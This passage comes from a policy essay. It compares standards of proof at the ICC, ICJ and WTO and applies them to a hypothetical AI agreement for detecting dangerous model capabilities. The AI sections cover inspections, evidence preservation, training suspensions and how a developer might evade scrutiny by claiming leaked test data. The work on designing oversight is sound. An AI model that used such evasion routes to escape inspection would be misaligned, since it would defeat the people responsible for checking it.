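The case of Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, shows that evidence can pass the early steps and fail the last. Prosecutors accused him of crimes against humanity during the violence after the country's 2010 presidential election. The ICC issued a warrant in November 2011 and took him into custody the same month.

In June 2013, two of the three pre-trial judges adjourned the confirmation proceedings. They found the evidence insufficient to confirm the charges but not weak enough to reject them outright. They were troubled that the Prosecutor relied heavily on press articles and reports by NGOs for important parts of the case. After receiving more evidence, the judges confirmed the charges in June 2014, again by two to one.

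Gbagbo's trial opened in January 2016. Three years later, the trial judges acquitted him by a majority after hearing the prosecution's evidence, without needing to hear a defence case. He left detention in 2019 after more than seven years in custody, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the acquittal in 2021.

A more recent case concerns killings in former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC Court Sends Duterte Case to Trial* (2026), three pre-trial judges unanimously confirmed all the charges on 23 April. They found substantial grounds to believe that he had committed murder and attempted murder as crimes against humanity between November 2011 and March 2019.

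The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) sets out how long each step took.

| Step | Request or hearing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 24 May 2021 | 15 September 2021 |
| Arrest warrant | 10 February 2025 | 7 March 2025 |
| Confirmation of charges | 23–27 February 2026 | 23 April 2026 |

The parties also disagreed about what the Prosecutor had to prove to the required standard. The charges described 49 incidents with 78 victims, which the Prosecutor called a non-exhaustive list. The defence argued that there must be substantial grounds for each of the 49 incidents and for its link to Duterte. The judges replied that the defence seemed to confuse whether a suspect has had proper notice of the charges with whether the charges are defined clearly enough to limit what the trial judges may decide.

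The argument matters for any accusation based on a pattern, because a pattern can be much more certain than any of the incidents that make it up. Suppose each of 49 incidents is independently 80% likely to have happened as alleged. The chance that all 49 did is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 1 in 56,000, but the chance that at least 30 did is over 99%. A prosecutor could therefore be nearly certain of a campaign of killings but unsure about every individual killing. This would not be enough to convict someone of a particular murder, and the calculation fails if the same unreliable witness is the source for many of the incidents.

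### Do the steps blur in practice?

No one can say exactly how much higher "substantial grounds" is than "reasonable grounds". Ušacka acknowledged that judges may disagree at every stage about how much evidence is enough, and cited an earlier confirmation decision from which she had partly dissented. Critics can reasonably suspect that judges first decide whether a case seems strong enough and then describe it in the words of whichever article applies.

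In the al-Bashir appeal, two Sudanese organisations accepted that the thresholds differ, but argued that the majority and Judge Ušacka had applied the same one and merely weighed the evidence differently. The Prosecutor replied that a reasonable inference of genocidal intent could never have been enough under the majority's test, but clearly was enough under Ušacka's. The July 2010 decision supports the Prosecutor, because changing the test reversed the result without any new evidence.

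The Gbagbo case gives the critics more support. The two judges who adjourned the confirmation hearing in 2013 assumed that the Prosecutor had presented her strongest possible case after largely completing her investigation. Judges who expect a nearly finished case may start asking whether it would lead to a conviction. The third judge, Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, dissented, arguing that her colleagues demanded too much for that stage. The standard at trial was also disputed. The Prosecutor appealed against the acquittal partly on the ground that the trial judges had not clearly defined the standard they applied, but the Appeals Chamber rejected that argument by a majority.

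Judges have good reason to be fairly strict when confirming charges, since a trial takes years and the accused may spend them in detention. An acquittal does not prove that the judges who confirmed the charges made a mistake. A lower threshold is meant to let through some cases that later fail, and if every confirmed charge led to a conviction, the confirmation hearing would probably be as demanding as the trial.

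The standards for an arrest warrant, confirmation of charges and conviction differ most clearly in how they treat rival explanations of the evidence. A reasonable rival explanation does not prevent an arrest warrant, but it does prevent a conviction. At confirmation, the Rome Statute leaves judges to decide how much weaker that explanation must be, so the standards are most likely to become hard to tell apart at this stage.

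### Rising standards for an AI trigger

An AI agreement could also require more evidence for more intrusive acts, as the error-cost rule implies it should. Suppose that failing to act when the trigger has been met would do 100 units of harm, a needless inspection of a developer's records would do 5, and a wrong halt would do 150. An inspection would then be justified once the probability that the model met the trigger exceeded 5/105, or about 5%, while a halt would require a probability above 150/250, or 60%.

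The agreement would need to define its steps more clearly than the Rome Statute does. For each step, it could list the rival explanations that the evidence must exclude, such as leaked test questions or faulty marking. Governments could then debate whether the evidence excludes those explanations, which is a more definite question than how "reasonable" differs from "substantial".

An AI agreement would also have to prevent an early step from doing as much damage as a later one. Gbagbo's detention began on reasonable grounds and lasted longer than some prison sentences. A pause in training "until testing is complete" could become a long halt if the testing dragged on. The ICC has some protections against this, including a separate test of whether detention is necessary and periodic reviews of it. An AI agreement could go further and end each pause on a fixed date unless the evidence had met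 the next standard. It would need much shorter deadlines than the ICC's, because nearly five years passed between the request to investigate the Philippine killings and the confirmation of charges against Duterte.

The 2009 mistake would be especially harmful in an AI agreement. Suppose a model passes a test of dangerous capabilities and its developer replies that the questions had leaked. Inspectors can check this only with access to the training data or the model. If they had to rule out a leak before getting access, they would need the results of an inspection to justify the inspection. The developer could then block it with any reasonable explanation, true or not.

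## Provisional measures: acting on a plausible claim

The International Court of Justice took seven years to decide The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, but it issued its first orders after 73 days. These were provisional measures, binding interim orders that a court makes before deciding the case. To obtain them, The Gambia had to show, among other things, that the rights it claimed were plausible, but it did not have to prove genocide.

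The deposit dispute shows why courts need such orders. Suppose the landlord plans to tear out the scorched worktop before the hearing. An adjudicator can tell the landlord to leave it in place for two weeks without taking a view on who burned it. The delay does the landlord little harm, but if the worktop is thrown away, no one can examine it.

### The four conditions

In its 2020 order against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice applied four conditions, and an applicant must satisfy all of them.

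| Condition | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Prima facie jurisdiction | The treaty it relies on appears, at first sight, to give the Court power to decide the case |
| Plausible rights | The rights it claims are "at least plausible" |
| Link | The measures it requests would protect those rights |
| Urgency | There is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights before the final decision |

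Because the Court checks its jurisdiction only at first sight, it sometimes makes an interim order in a dispute it later finds it has no power to decide. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it justified the invasion partly by alleging that Ukraine was committing genocide. Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, arguing that a false allegation of genocide could not justify an attack. Eighteen days later, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 the judges held that they had no jurisdiction over the claim on which the order had rested, that the invasion breached the Convention, although a narrower part of the case could continue.

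### Where the plausibility test came from

For most of its history the Court did not openly consider how strong an applicant's case was before making an interim order. Judge Ronny Abraham objected to this in 2006, when Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on a river the countries share. The Court refused because Argentina had not shown an imminent risk of irreparable harm. Abraham agreed with the result, but wrote separately that because an interim order restricts what a sovereign state may do, another state's mere assertion of a right cannot justify one. He wanted the Court to do at least some checking that the right existed and was in danger. He did not insist on a particular formula, as long as the applicant's arguments were reasonably serious.

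The Court adopted the idea in 2009, in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture and other crimes, and asked the Court to order Senegal to keep him in the country in the meantime. The judges found the rights Belgium claimed plausible because they rested on a possible interpretation of the Convention against Torture. They still refused the order because Senegal had promised not to let Habré leave, so the matter was not urgent.

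A "possible interpretation" is a test of law. It suits disputes over what a treaty means, but in many cases the parties agree on the meaning and disagree about what happened. No one doubts, for example, that the Genocide Convention protects ethnic groups from genocide. If plausibility concerns only the existence of the right, any state that alleges genocide will pass the test, however weak its evidence, and the check Abraham wanted disappears. Extending the test to the facts would require the Court to assess evidence within weeks, before either side has had time to collect it, and the Court may then seem to have prejudged the case.

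The Court came closest to a factual test in 2017, in an earlier case between Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine relied on a treaty against financing terrorism. It alleged that Russia had supplied weapons and money to armed groups in eastern Ukraine, including the one that shot down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. The treaty applies only if the person providing the funds intends them to be used for terrorist acts, or knows that they will be. Such acts include attacks meant to kill civilians to intimidate a population. The Court accepted that many civilians had died, but found that Ukraine had not produced enough evidence to make either the required intention or knowledge, or the purpose of intimidation, plausible. It therefore made no order on this part of the case.

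The same order did protect some rights under a treaty against racial discrimination. It required Russia, which had seized Crimea in 2014, to lift limits on the Crimean Tatars' representative institutions, including the Mejlis, an assembly Russia had banned. In its January 2024 judgment, the Court found that the ban did not breach the treaty, but that Russia had broken international law by keeping it in place after the 2017 order. A state must therefore obey an interim order even if it is right about the underlying dispute.

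In January 2024 the Court also ruled on South Africa's request for measures against Israel over the war in Gaza. It concluded within 28 days of the application that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide. It ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts, allow in humanitarian aid and preserve evidence, among other measures, but did not order the suspension of military operations that South Africa had requested.

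In a BBC interview that April, Joan Donoghue, who had presided over the Court when it made the order, said it had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim. She corrected reports by many journalists and politicians that the Court had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide.

Her account fits the order's wording, which refers throughout to the plausibility of rights. It does not explain why the judges reviewed casualty figures, UN reports on conditions in Gaza and statements by Israeli officials before finding the rights plausible. That evidence has no bearing on whether the Genocide Convention protects Palestinians. The Court seems to require some factual support for an allegation but to be unwilling to say how much, a habit Higgins had criticised in *Oil Platforms*.

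### The 2020 order against Myanmar

The Gambia filed its case on 11 November 2019 and asked for provisional measures in the same document. Aung San Suu Kyi led Myanmar's delegation at the hearings from 10 to 12 December. Its lawyers argued that the Court should act only if the claim itself was plausible, and that a plausible claim of genocide needed evidence of genocidal intent. They said the charge was so grave that the Court should ask whether genocidal intent was plausibly the *only* inference the evidence allowed. The Gambia replied that this would amount to deciding the merits.

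Myanmar was in effect asking the International Court of Justice to apply the test used at the end of a case, much as the ICC's judges had wrongly applied a trial standard to al-Bashir's arrest warrant. The Court declined. Because provisional measures exist to protect rights until the final decision, it did not consider the gravity of the charge a decisive reason to determine at that stage whether genocidal intent existed.

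The Court based its finding of plausibility on three pieces of evidence. Myanmar had conceded at the hearing that its forces might have used disproportionate force in some cases and might not have distinguished clearly enough between fighters and civilians. The UN General Assembly had condemned the violence in a resolution of December 2018, and the Fact-Finding Mission had reached a conclusion about genocidal intent. Because the General Assembly was largely reacting to the Mission's findings, the Court was relying mainly on one investigation, confirmed in part by Myanmar's own admission.

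The Court did not explain in its order why evidence of intent had mattered so much in 2017 and apparently mattered less now. It may have applied much the same test to stronger evidence, since the Mission had already compiled the evidence of intent against Myanmar, while Ukraine had no comparable report on Russia. Vice-President Xue Hanqin seriously doubted that the evidence plausibly showed genocide rather than the long-standing mistreatment of a minority, but she voted for the measures.

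On urgency, the Court cited the Mission's warning about the roughly 600,000 Rohingya still in Rakhine State. Myanmar pointed to its plans to bring refugees home and hold soldiers accountable. The Court observed that these plans did not "remove the possibility" of irreparable harm, and that Myanmar had presented no concrete measures aimed at protecting the Rohingya as a group. Senegal, by contrast, had defeated Belgium's request by promising to do one specific thing about Habré.

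On 23 January 2020, all 17 judges voted for four measures, which were narrower than The Gambia's six requests.

| The Gambia's request | The Court's response |
|---|---|
| Prevent genocidal acts, including a list of specific abuses | Ordered, in the Convention's own words |
| Ensure that the army and armed groups under Myanmar's influence do not commit such acts | Ordered |
| Do not destroy evidence | Ordered, with a duty to take effective steps to preserve it |
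| Neither side to aggravate the dispute | Not considered necessary |
| Both sides to report within four months | Myanmar alone to report within four months, then every six months |
| Give UN investigators access | Not considered necessary |

The first two measures mostly required Myanmar to obey a treaty that already bound it. An innocent government would have lost almost nothing by complying, so under the error-cost rule even a small chance of genocide justified them. Giving investigators access would have been a real burden on Myanmar, and the Court refused to order it, saying only that it was unnecessary in the circumstances. The refusal left the accused state in sole charge of the evidence on its territory.

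### What happened to the order

The Gambia could comment on Myanmar's six-monthly reports, but outsiders could not check them. The Court did not immediately release the details of the first report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Myanmar updates top UN court on measures to protect Rohingya minority*. As of February 2026, the reports had only recently become public, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Before then, the Court had published compliance reports only in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* cases of the 1970s. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes an amendment to the Court's Rules under which the Court should publish such reports as soon as possible. The blog expresses hope that this will help with what it calls the Court's "growing compliance crisis".

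Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that The Gambia, in its final arguments, asked for restitution and compensation for breaches of the first three measures, and that Myanmar asked the International Court of Justice to reject these claims. The Court dealt with the claims one measure at a time in paragraphs 627 to 645 of its November 2026 judgment, separately from the remedies for genocide. The IIMM, the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, reports one breach from this part of the judgment. Myanmar had breached the third measure by failing in its duty to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation.

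This finding came almost seven years after the order, when any destroyed evidence was probably beyond recovery. It may still matter for other respondents, because violating provisional measures can affect what the Court later orders a state to do. Jane Hofbauer and Philipp Janig explain in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court usually presumes that a state found to have broken the law will not do so again, and therefore does not order it to give guarantees. In earlier cases, an applicant could in practice overcome that presumption only by showing that the respondent had consistently violated provisional measures. In Myanmar's case, the Court did not mention the presumption, and inferred the risk of repetition from the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denials.

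### Tuna and nuclear fuel at the law of the sea tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights and to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. In two early cases about disputed science, the Tribunal did not yet apply a separate plausibility test, so most of the argument was about urgency and risk.

In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The three countries had agreed on national quotas, but Japan was catching additional fish under a programme that it said would reduce uncertainty about whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought the additional catch endangered the stock. All three accepted that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level on record.

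The Tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. It nevertheless called on the parties to act with "prudence and caution", and ordered all three to keep to the last quotas they had agreed. Japan could continue its experiment only if the others consented or if it counted the experimental catch against its quota. A year later, an arbitral tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order.

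In 2001 Ireland asked the same Tribunal to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and argued that the consequences would be irreversible once plutonium entered the plant. The United Kingdom replied that the risk was negligible and assured the Tribunal that the plant would cause no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea in the following months.

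The Tribunal did not stop the plant, because the judges did not think the situation urgent enough to justify Ireland's request in the short period before an arbitral tribunal took over the case. They ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks, monitor its effects on the Irish Sea and devise ways to prevent pollution. Judge Rüdiger Wolfrum warned that if scientific uncertainty alone were enough, applicants would get interim measures almost automatically.

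Two differences explain why Japan had to hold back when the United Kingdom did not. In the tuna case, the parties agreed that the stock was in serious trouble and were uncertain only about whether more fishing would make it worse. Ireland had no comparable agreed fact. The restraint on Japan was also mild, since it could still fish up to its quota and continue the experiment within that limit, whereas Ireland wanted a finished plant to stand idle.

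| Interim decision | Days from request | What the applicant wanted stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999) | 28 | Experimental fishing | Stopped unless within quota or by consent |
| MOX Plant (2001) | 24 | Start-up of a nuclear fuel plant | Not stopped; exchange of information ordered |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar (2020) | 73 | Genocidal acts | Ordered, in the treaty's terms |
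| Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | 18 | A military invasion | Ordered; Russia ignored it |
| South Africa v. Israel (January 2024) | 28 | Military operations in Gaza | Not stopped; other measures ordered |

### When people read an interim order as a verdict

The reporting on Gaza illustrates a common objection to provisional measures, which is that few people read the court's explanation that it has not decided the merits. A government may therefore suffer most of the political damage of a genocide judgment within a month of the application, on evidence it has hardly had time to answer and perhaps years before the final judgment. Applicants know this, and some may sue mainly to obtain the interim order.

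Defenders of the practice can point to the 2020 order, in which the Court stated that it "cannot at this stage make definitive findings of fact" and that its decision in no way prejudges the merits. The judges' later votes suggest that they saw no contradiction in protecting the Rohingya on a plausible claim and later rejecting the claim as unproved. Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Sebutinde and Kress all voted for the measures in January 2020, and all five dissented in 2026 from the finding that Myanmar had committed genocide.

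A refusal to order provisional measures does not mean that the claim will fail. In 2017 the Court ordered no measures on Ukraine's claims under the treaty on terrorist financing, but in 2024 it found that Russia had breached that treaty by failing to investigate suspects whom Ukraine had identified.

These replies show that judges can keep the two questions apart, but not that the public will. The word "plausible" adds to the confusion because in ordinary English a plausible accusation is one that may well be true. A court could reduce the confusion by stating, next to each measure, what it has not decided. An applicant's incentive to sue for publicity would be harder to remove. But if a court refused urgent protection for that reason, possible victims would go unprotected because other people misread its orders.

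### Interim orders for an AI trigger

The trigger discussed earlier covers models that can carry out cyberattacks without human help. An employee of a foreign developer might leak test results in which an unreleased model succeeds at most of the relevant tasks. The results might look authentic, but the training data might have included the tasks. This evidence would be too weak for a trigger finding under most of the standards discussed so far, but it would make the claim plausible in the factual sense, and an interim order could keep the matter open until someone can determine whether the trigger has been met.

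The least burdensome measure is to preserve evidence, including saved copies of the model, training logs and test records. Myanmar's case shows the weakness of leaving preservation to the accused. An AI order could require the developer to deposit a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing useful about its contents. A hash does not prevent deletion, so the most important files would also need a sealed copy in joint custody.

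A plausible claim could also justify an order to give inspectors access. The ICJ did not think such an order necessary in 2020, but the case for one is stronger under an AI agreement, because a few days of testing might settle whether the model has the capability. Access would put the developer's trade secrets at some risk, which the order could limit by having inspectors run their tests on the developer's own machines.

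A short suspension of training is more burdensome, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on urgency. Suppose again that a missed trigger would do 100 units of harm and a wrong halt 150, and that the 150 units build up evenly over a year. A wrong 30-day suspension then does 150 × 30/365, or about 12.3, units of harm. If the model meets the trigger, the suspension prevents only the harm that would otherwise become unavoidable during those 30 days. If the chance of that is 20%, the suspension prevents 20 units on average, and the error-cost rule gives a threshold of 12.3/(12.3 + 20), or 38%.

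| Chance that the harm becomes unavoidable within 30 days | Expected harm prevented if the trigger is met | Probability needed to justify suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 units | 86% |
| 20% | 20 units | 38% |
| 50% | 50 units | 20% |

If little can go wrong within the month, a merely plausible claim cannot justify even a short suspension, and the decision-maker should test the model while training continues. The case for acting is much stronger if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because no one can recall them afterwards. Even then, the order could forbid only publication and let training continue, just as Japan could keep fishing within its quota. An order might be unnecessary if the developer made a specific promise, such as not to release the model before a given date, and inspectors could verify compliance.

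The decision-maker would have to be quick. Even the 18 days that the ICJ took in 2022 may be too long if a training run is nearly finished. An agreement could let a duty judge order a developer to preserve files within a day, on written evidence alone, and leave orders for access or suspension to a hearing a week or two later. It should also penalise disobedience separately, so that a developer who kept training during a suspension would be in breach even if its model later passed the tests. The ICJ found Russia in breach of its order on the Mejlis in a similar way, although it did not find that the ban on the Mejlis was itself unlawful.

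A plausible claim could not justify a trigger finding or a halt lasting months, because the decision-maker would not have found that the model probably has the capability. It also could not justify irreversible measures. An order to delete a model's weights would destroy the developer's work and the best evidence of what the model could do. The same objection applies to bombing a data centre, which the MIRI draft would allow as a last resort.

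## Japan's apple restrictions at the WTO: the prima facie case and the shifting burden

A government accused of breaking an agreement often holds the evidence that would settle the matter, and may prefer to say nothing. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on international trade, a government that stays silent risks losing the case once its accuser has produced enough evidence. Panels hear the disputes, and for about 25 years the losing side could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body.

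### The rule from the wool shirts case

In *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), India challenged an American limit on imports of its woven wool shirts and blouses. India argued that the United States was relying on an exception to the trade rules and so had to prove that the exception applied. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that a government must prove a true defence, but held that the textile rules at issue were part of a negotiated balance of rights, so India had to prove a breach. India did so, and the United States could not rebut its case.

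Under the general rule in that decision, whoever asserts a claim or a defence must produce enough evidence to raise a presumption that it is true. The other side then loses unless it rebuts the presumption. The amount of evidence required varies "from measure to measure, provision to provision, and case to case". A complainant that has produced enough evidence has made a prima facie case.

The Appellate Body wrote that the burden then "shifts", but only the duty to produce evidence moves, as in the deposit dispute. If the panel had still been undecided after the United States answered, India would have lost, even though the United States had not proved that it obeyed the rules.

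### Fire blight and the American case

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Infected fruit oozes bacteria, and wind, rain, insects and birds carry them to open flowers. Growers first reported the disease in New York State in 1793, and it later reached New Zealand, Britain and much of Europe. Japan said it was free of fire blight, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the case.

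Japan admitted American apples only if they met ten requirements. The main ones were:

- The apples had to come from designated disease-free orchards in Washington or Oregon.
- A 500-metre buffer zone had to surround each orchard, and one blighted plant in the zone disqualified the orchard.
- Officials had to inspect the orchard and the zone at least three times a year.
- Exporters had to treat the fruit, the harvesting containers and the packing plant with chlorine.

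The United States requested a panel in 2002, relying on the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which forbids members to maintain such restrictions "without sufficient scientific evidence". The panel's report, *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003), interprets this as requiring a rational or objective relationship between the restriction and the evidence.

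The United States limited its case to mature, symptomless apples, which it said were the only kind it exported. It argued that there was no evidence that such apples become infected or carry the bacteria inside them, and that they rarely carry any on the surface. It also argued that any surface bacteria would be unlikely to survive storage and shipping, and that nothing would carry them from the fruit to a susceptible plant.

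### Proving a negative

The United States could not directly prove that no apple would ever spread the disease, because no one can inspect every apple. The panel instead required it to raise a presumption that no relevant scientific studies or reports supported Japan's restrictions. This was more manageable because a government can survey the research on a disease. Japan could rebut the presumption by producing a study, which the panel would then weigh.

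Japan's main study, published in 1990, reported bacteria in harvested apples but did not specify whether the apples were mature or free of symptoms. It also combined experiments done in different places and under different conditions without describing them precisely. A 1998 paper that Japan cited only repeated the earlier findings, so it added no independent support.

The panel consulted four specialists in plant disease. They agreed that no evidence showed that mature apples had ever brought fire blight to a disease-free area, and that the likelihood of this was negligible. One of them, Chris Hayward, defined "negligible" as between zero and one in a million.

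A record of shipments without outbreaks could hardly establish such a low risk by itself. If each shipment independently has a probability *p* of causing an outbreak, the chance that *n* shipments cause none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest risk still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk per shipment is below one in a million would therefore take about three million shipments without an outbreak. The United States cited 35 years without a reported outbreak from its exported apples. Japan replied that the ten largest markets for those apples had tropical or desert climates, where fire blight would not easily become established.

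Dividing the route of infection into steps is more practical. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 apples carries the bacteria and that the bacteria survive the journey on 1 in 10 of those. If 1 in 20 of the surviving cases ends up near a susceptible plant, and 1 in 50 of these infects it, the risk per apple is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Evidence that each step is fairly unlikely can thus establish that the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Whether that is negligible depends on the volume of trade, since ten million such apples would cause ten infections on average. The panel's account of Hayward's definition does not specify whether the figure is per apple, per shipment or per year.

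The panel followed the same steps but described the chances in words. It found the risk negligible and Japan's restrictions clearly disproportionate to it, especially the buffer zone and the three inspections. But none of the specialists was comfortable with removing all controls at once, and one, Klaus Geider, advised against exporting apples from severely blighted orchards. Their caution might have justified a narrower set of rules, but Japan had defended all ten requirements as inseparable.

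### Japan's other routes of infection

Japan also argued that immature or damaged apples might arrive by mistake or through illegal shipments. It cited the codling moth larvae that inspectors in Taiwan had found in American apples in 2002 as evidence that export controls could fail. The United States had offered no evidence about infected apples, so Japan argued on appeal that the panel had made Japan prove that such apples might arrive before the United States had established a prima facie case.

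The WTO's Appellate Body rejected the argument in November 2003. The United States had to prove that Japan's restrictions lacked sufficient scientific support, but Japan had to prove the facts it raised in its own defence. Japan had carried the burden of proof on those facts from the start, so no burden had shifted.

| Allegation | Who had to support it | The panel's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No sound evidence shows that mature, symptomless apples spread fire blight | United States | Supported |
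| Infected apples could arrive by mistake or illegally | Japan | A legitimate concern, but a "small" or "debatable" risk |
| Bacteria in infected apples could survive the journey | Japan | Supported |
| The bacteria would then be likely to infect a plant in Japan | Japan | Not supported |

Japan lost on the point in the last row of the table. Experiments with discarded apples had produced no visible infection, and the specialists thought the sequence of events needed for infection was unlikely.

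The Appellate Body also explained why the American case was sufficient without evidence on infected apples. It noted that the United States normally exported mature fruit, and that nothing in the record suggested it had ever sent Japan any other kind. Under Japan's approach, a complainant would have had to disprove every risk a respondent could imagine, including purely theoretical ones.

As a fallback, Japan invoked the agreement's provision allowing provisional restrictions where the scientific evidence is insufficient, arguing that some questions about fire blight remained unanswered. The panel made Japan prove that this provision applied and found that it did not, since scientists had studied the disease for 200 years. Japan also wanted its assessment of the science to take precedence over the specialists' views in the panel's analysis, but the Appellate Body refused to defer to Japan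 to that extent.

Panels may not use experts to make a complainant's case for it. In an earlier dispute over Japanese tests on imported fruit, a panel ruled for the United States based on an alternative test that the panel's experts had suggested but the United States had never argued for. The Appellate Body reversed that finding. In the apples case, the experts helped the panel assess arguments the parties had already made.

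### When a government withholds the documents

Japan argued that the United States naturally had more information about fire blight because the disease was common there. The panel did not think this justified a heavier burden on the United States. Almost all the evidence was public, and Japan could have commissioned research in other countries. A complainant is in a much weaker position when the respondent has the only copy of a contract.

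Brazil faced this problem in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). It alleged that Canada's export credit agency had subsidised sales of regional jets, and the panel asked Canada for the agency's financing terms for one sale. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet established a prima facie case and that the panel's procedures did not adequately protect confidential business information.

The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel may need information to decide whether there is a prima facie case, and a government cannot make that decision for itself. Canada had itself proposed the original confidentiality procedures, which the panel adopted with one change. Members have a legal duty to answer a panel's requests, because otherwise a respondent could prevent the panel from finding the facts.

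The Appellate Body held that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal, as a conclusion it can reasonably reach from the refusal and the other facts, not as a punishment. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was on better terms than the market offered. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" otherwise, but it found no legal error in the panel's decision, so Brazil lost the point.

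This result is awkward because Canada had withheld the terms of the loan. Brazil could have compared what it knew about the loan with commercial rates, but it could not supply the missing terms. The Appellate Body noted that Brazil could bring another case. Brazil did so, and in May 2001 it asked the new panel to request documents on Canadian financing of aircraft sales, as its letter in the WTO's records shows.

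Panels have rarely drawn adverse inferences since, although one did so after Turkey repeatedly refused to answer questions about its rice imports. The WTO's subsidies agreement gives firmer guidance for some disputes over a subsidy's harmful effects, where a panel "should draw adverse inferences" from non-cooperation. A respondent in such a dispute therefore knows in advance that refusing to cooperate is likely to count against it.

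### When does the burden shift?

Panels seldom say when a complainant has established a prima facie case. The legal scholar John Barceló, in an abstract published in International Law Reporter's *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement* (2008), calls the Appellate Body's terms "disturbingly ambiguous" and warns that a future panel might interpret a prima facie case as requiring overwhelming proof. The apples case supports his complaint, because the Appellate Body could say only that the panel "appears to have concluded" that the evidence on mature apples was enough.

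The WTO's Appellate Body said in its 2001 *Thailand* report, on duties on Polish steel, that a panel need not make a separate finding each time a party meets its burden. The parties submit evidence in overlapping rounds, and by the end the panel can weigh it all together. This works well if both sides have answered fully, but it is less fair to a respondent that stays silent because it believes the complainant has proved nothing, and learns only from the final report that it was wrong.

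### The WTO in 2026

The Appellate Body that made these rulings no longer functions, because the United States has blocked appointments to all seven seats. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time on 24 November. The United States again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

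Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and so keep the panel's report from taking legal force. Around 60 WTO members have joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration, according to IDOS's *After Yaoundé*. The EESC, an EU advisory body, estimates that these members account for about 60% of world trade. WTO members are discussing reform, including ways to make panel reports final. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) reports that in September the members agreed they first needed to relearn the system's history.

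### Making an AI developer answer

An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than an accuser. An agreement could therefore follow *Canada – Aircraft* and let a panel request records before the accuser has established a prima facie case. One credible, specific piece of evidence, such as a leaked test result for an identified model, should be enough to justify the request. The panel's own inspectors should examine the records, so that a rival cannot use an accusation to obtain trade secrets.

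A prima facie case should require more, because a developer that fails to answer it will lose. For a trigger concerning cyberattacks without human help, the accuser might produce authenticated test results above the agreed level, evidence that they came from the developer's model, and a second independent source. A large purchase of chips would not be enough, since many models trained on such chips might lack the capability. The accuser would not have to disprove every innocent explanation in advance. If the developer claims that the test questions had leaked or that a person secretly helped the model, it should have to support that claim, just as Japan had to support its claims about other routes of infection.

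| The developer's response | Does it count as an answer? |
|---|---|
| A denial without evidence | No |
| A summary of its own tests | Only in part, because it may omit successful attempts |
| Evidence that the test questions had leaked | Yes, if inspectors can check the training data and the model's scores on unaffected tasks |
| Access to the exact model for new tests | Yes |
| Refusal to protect trade secrets | No, if inspectors offer to test on the developer's own machines |

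A developer that wants to show its model lacks the capability also has to prove a negative. It could divide the attack into steps, such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network. If the model reliably fails at even one essential step, it cannot complete the attack. But 300 failures in 300 independent attempts show only that the success rate is probably below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who ran the model a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The number of tests should therefore reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make, and the testers must try hard to make the model succeed.

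A developer can rebut the accuser's case without proving that the model is safe. Suppose a halt requires a 60% probability that the trigger has been met, and the accuser's evidence puts it at 75%. If the developer's tests lower it to 50%, there should be no halt, because the accuser still bears the burden of persuasion.

The panel should give written notice when it finds a prima facie case, listing the points the developer must answer and setting a deadline, to avoid the WTO's vagueness. The agreement should also specify what happens if the developer refuses to answer, since a panel with discretion might decline to draw any inference, as in Brazil's case. A trigger finding should remain in force during an appeal. Otherwise, a government could block it indefinitely by leaving the appeal body without judges.

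## Hormone-treated beef and Antarctic whaling: how far judges defer to a state's science

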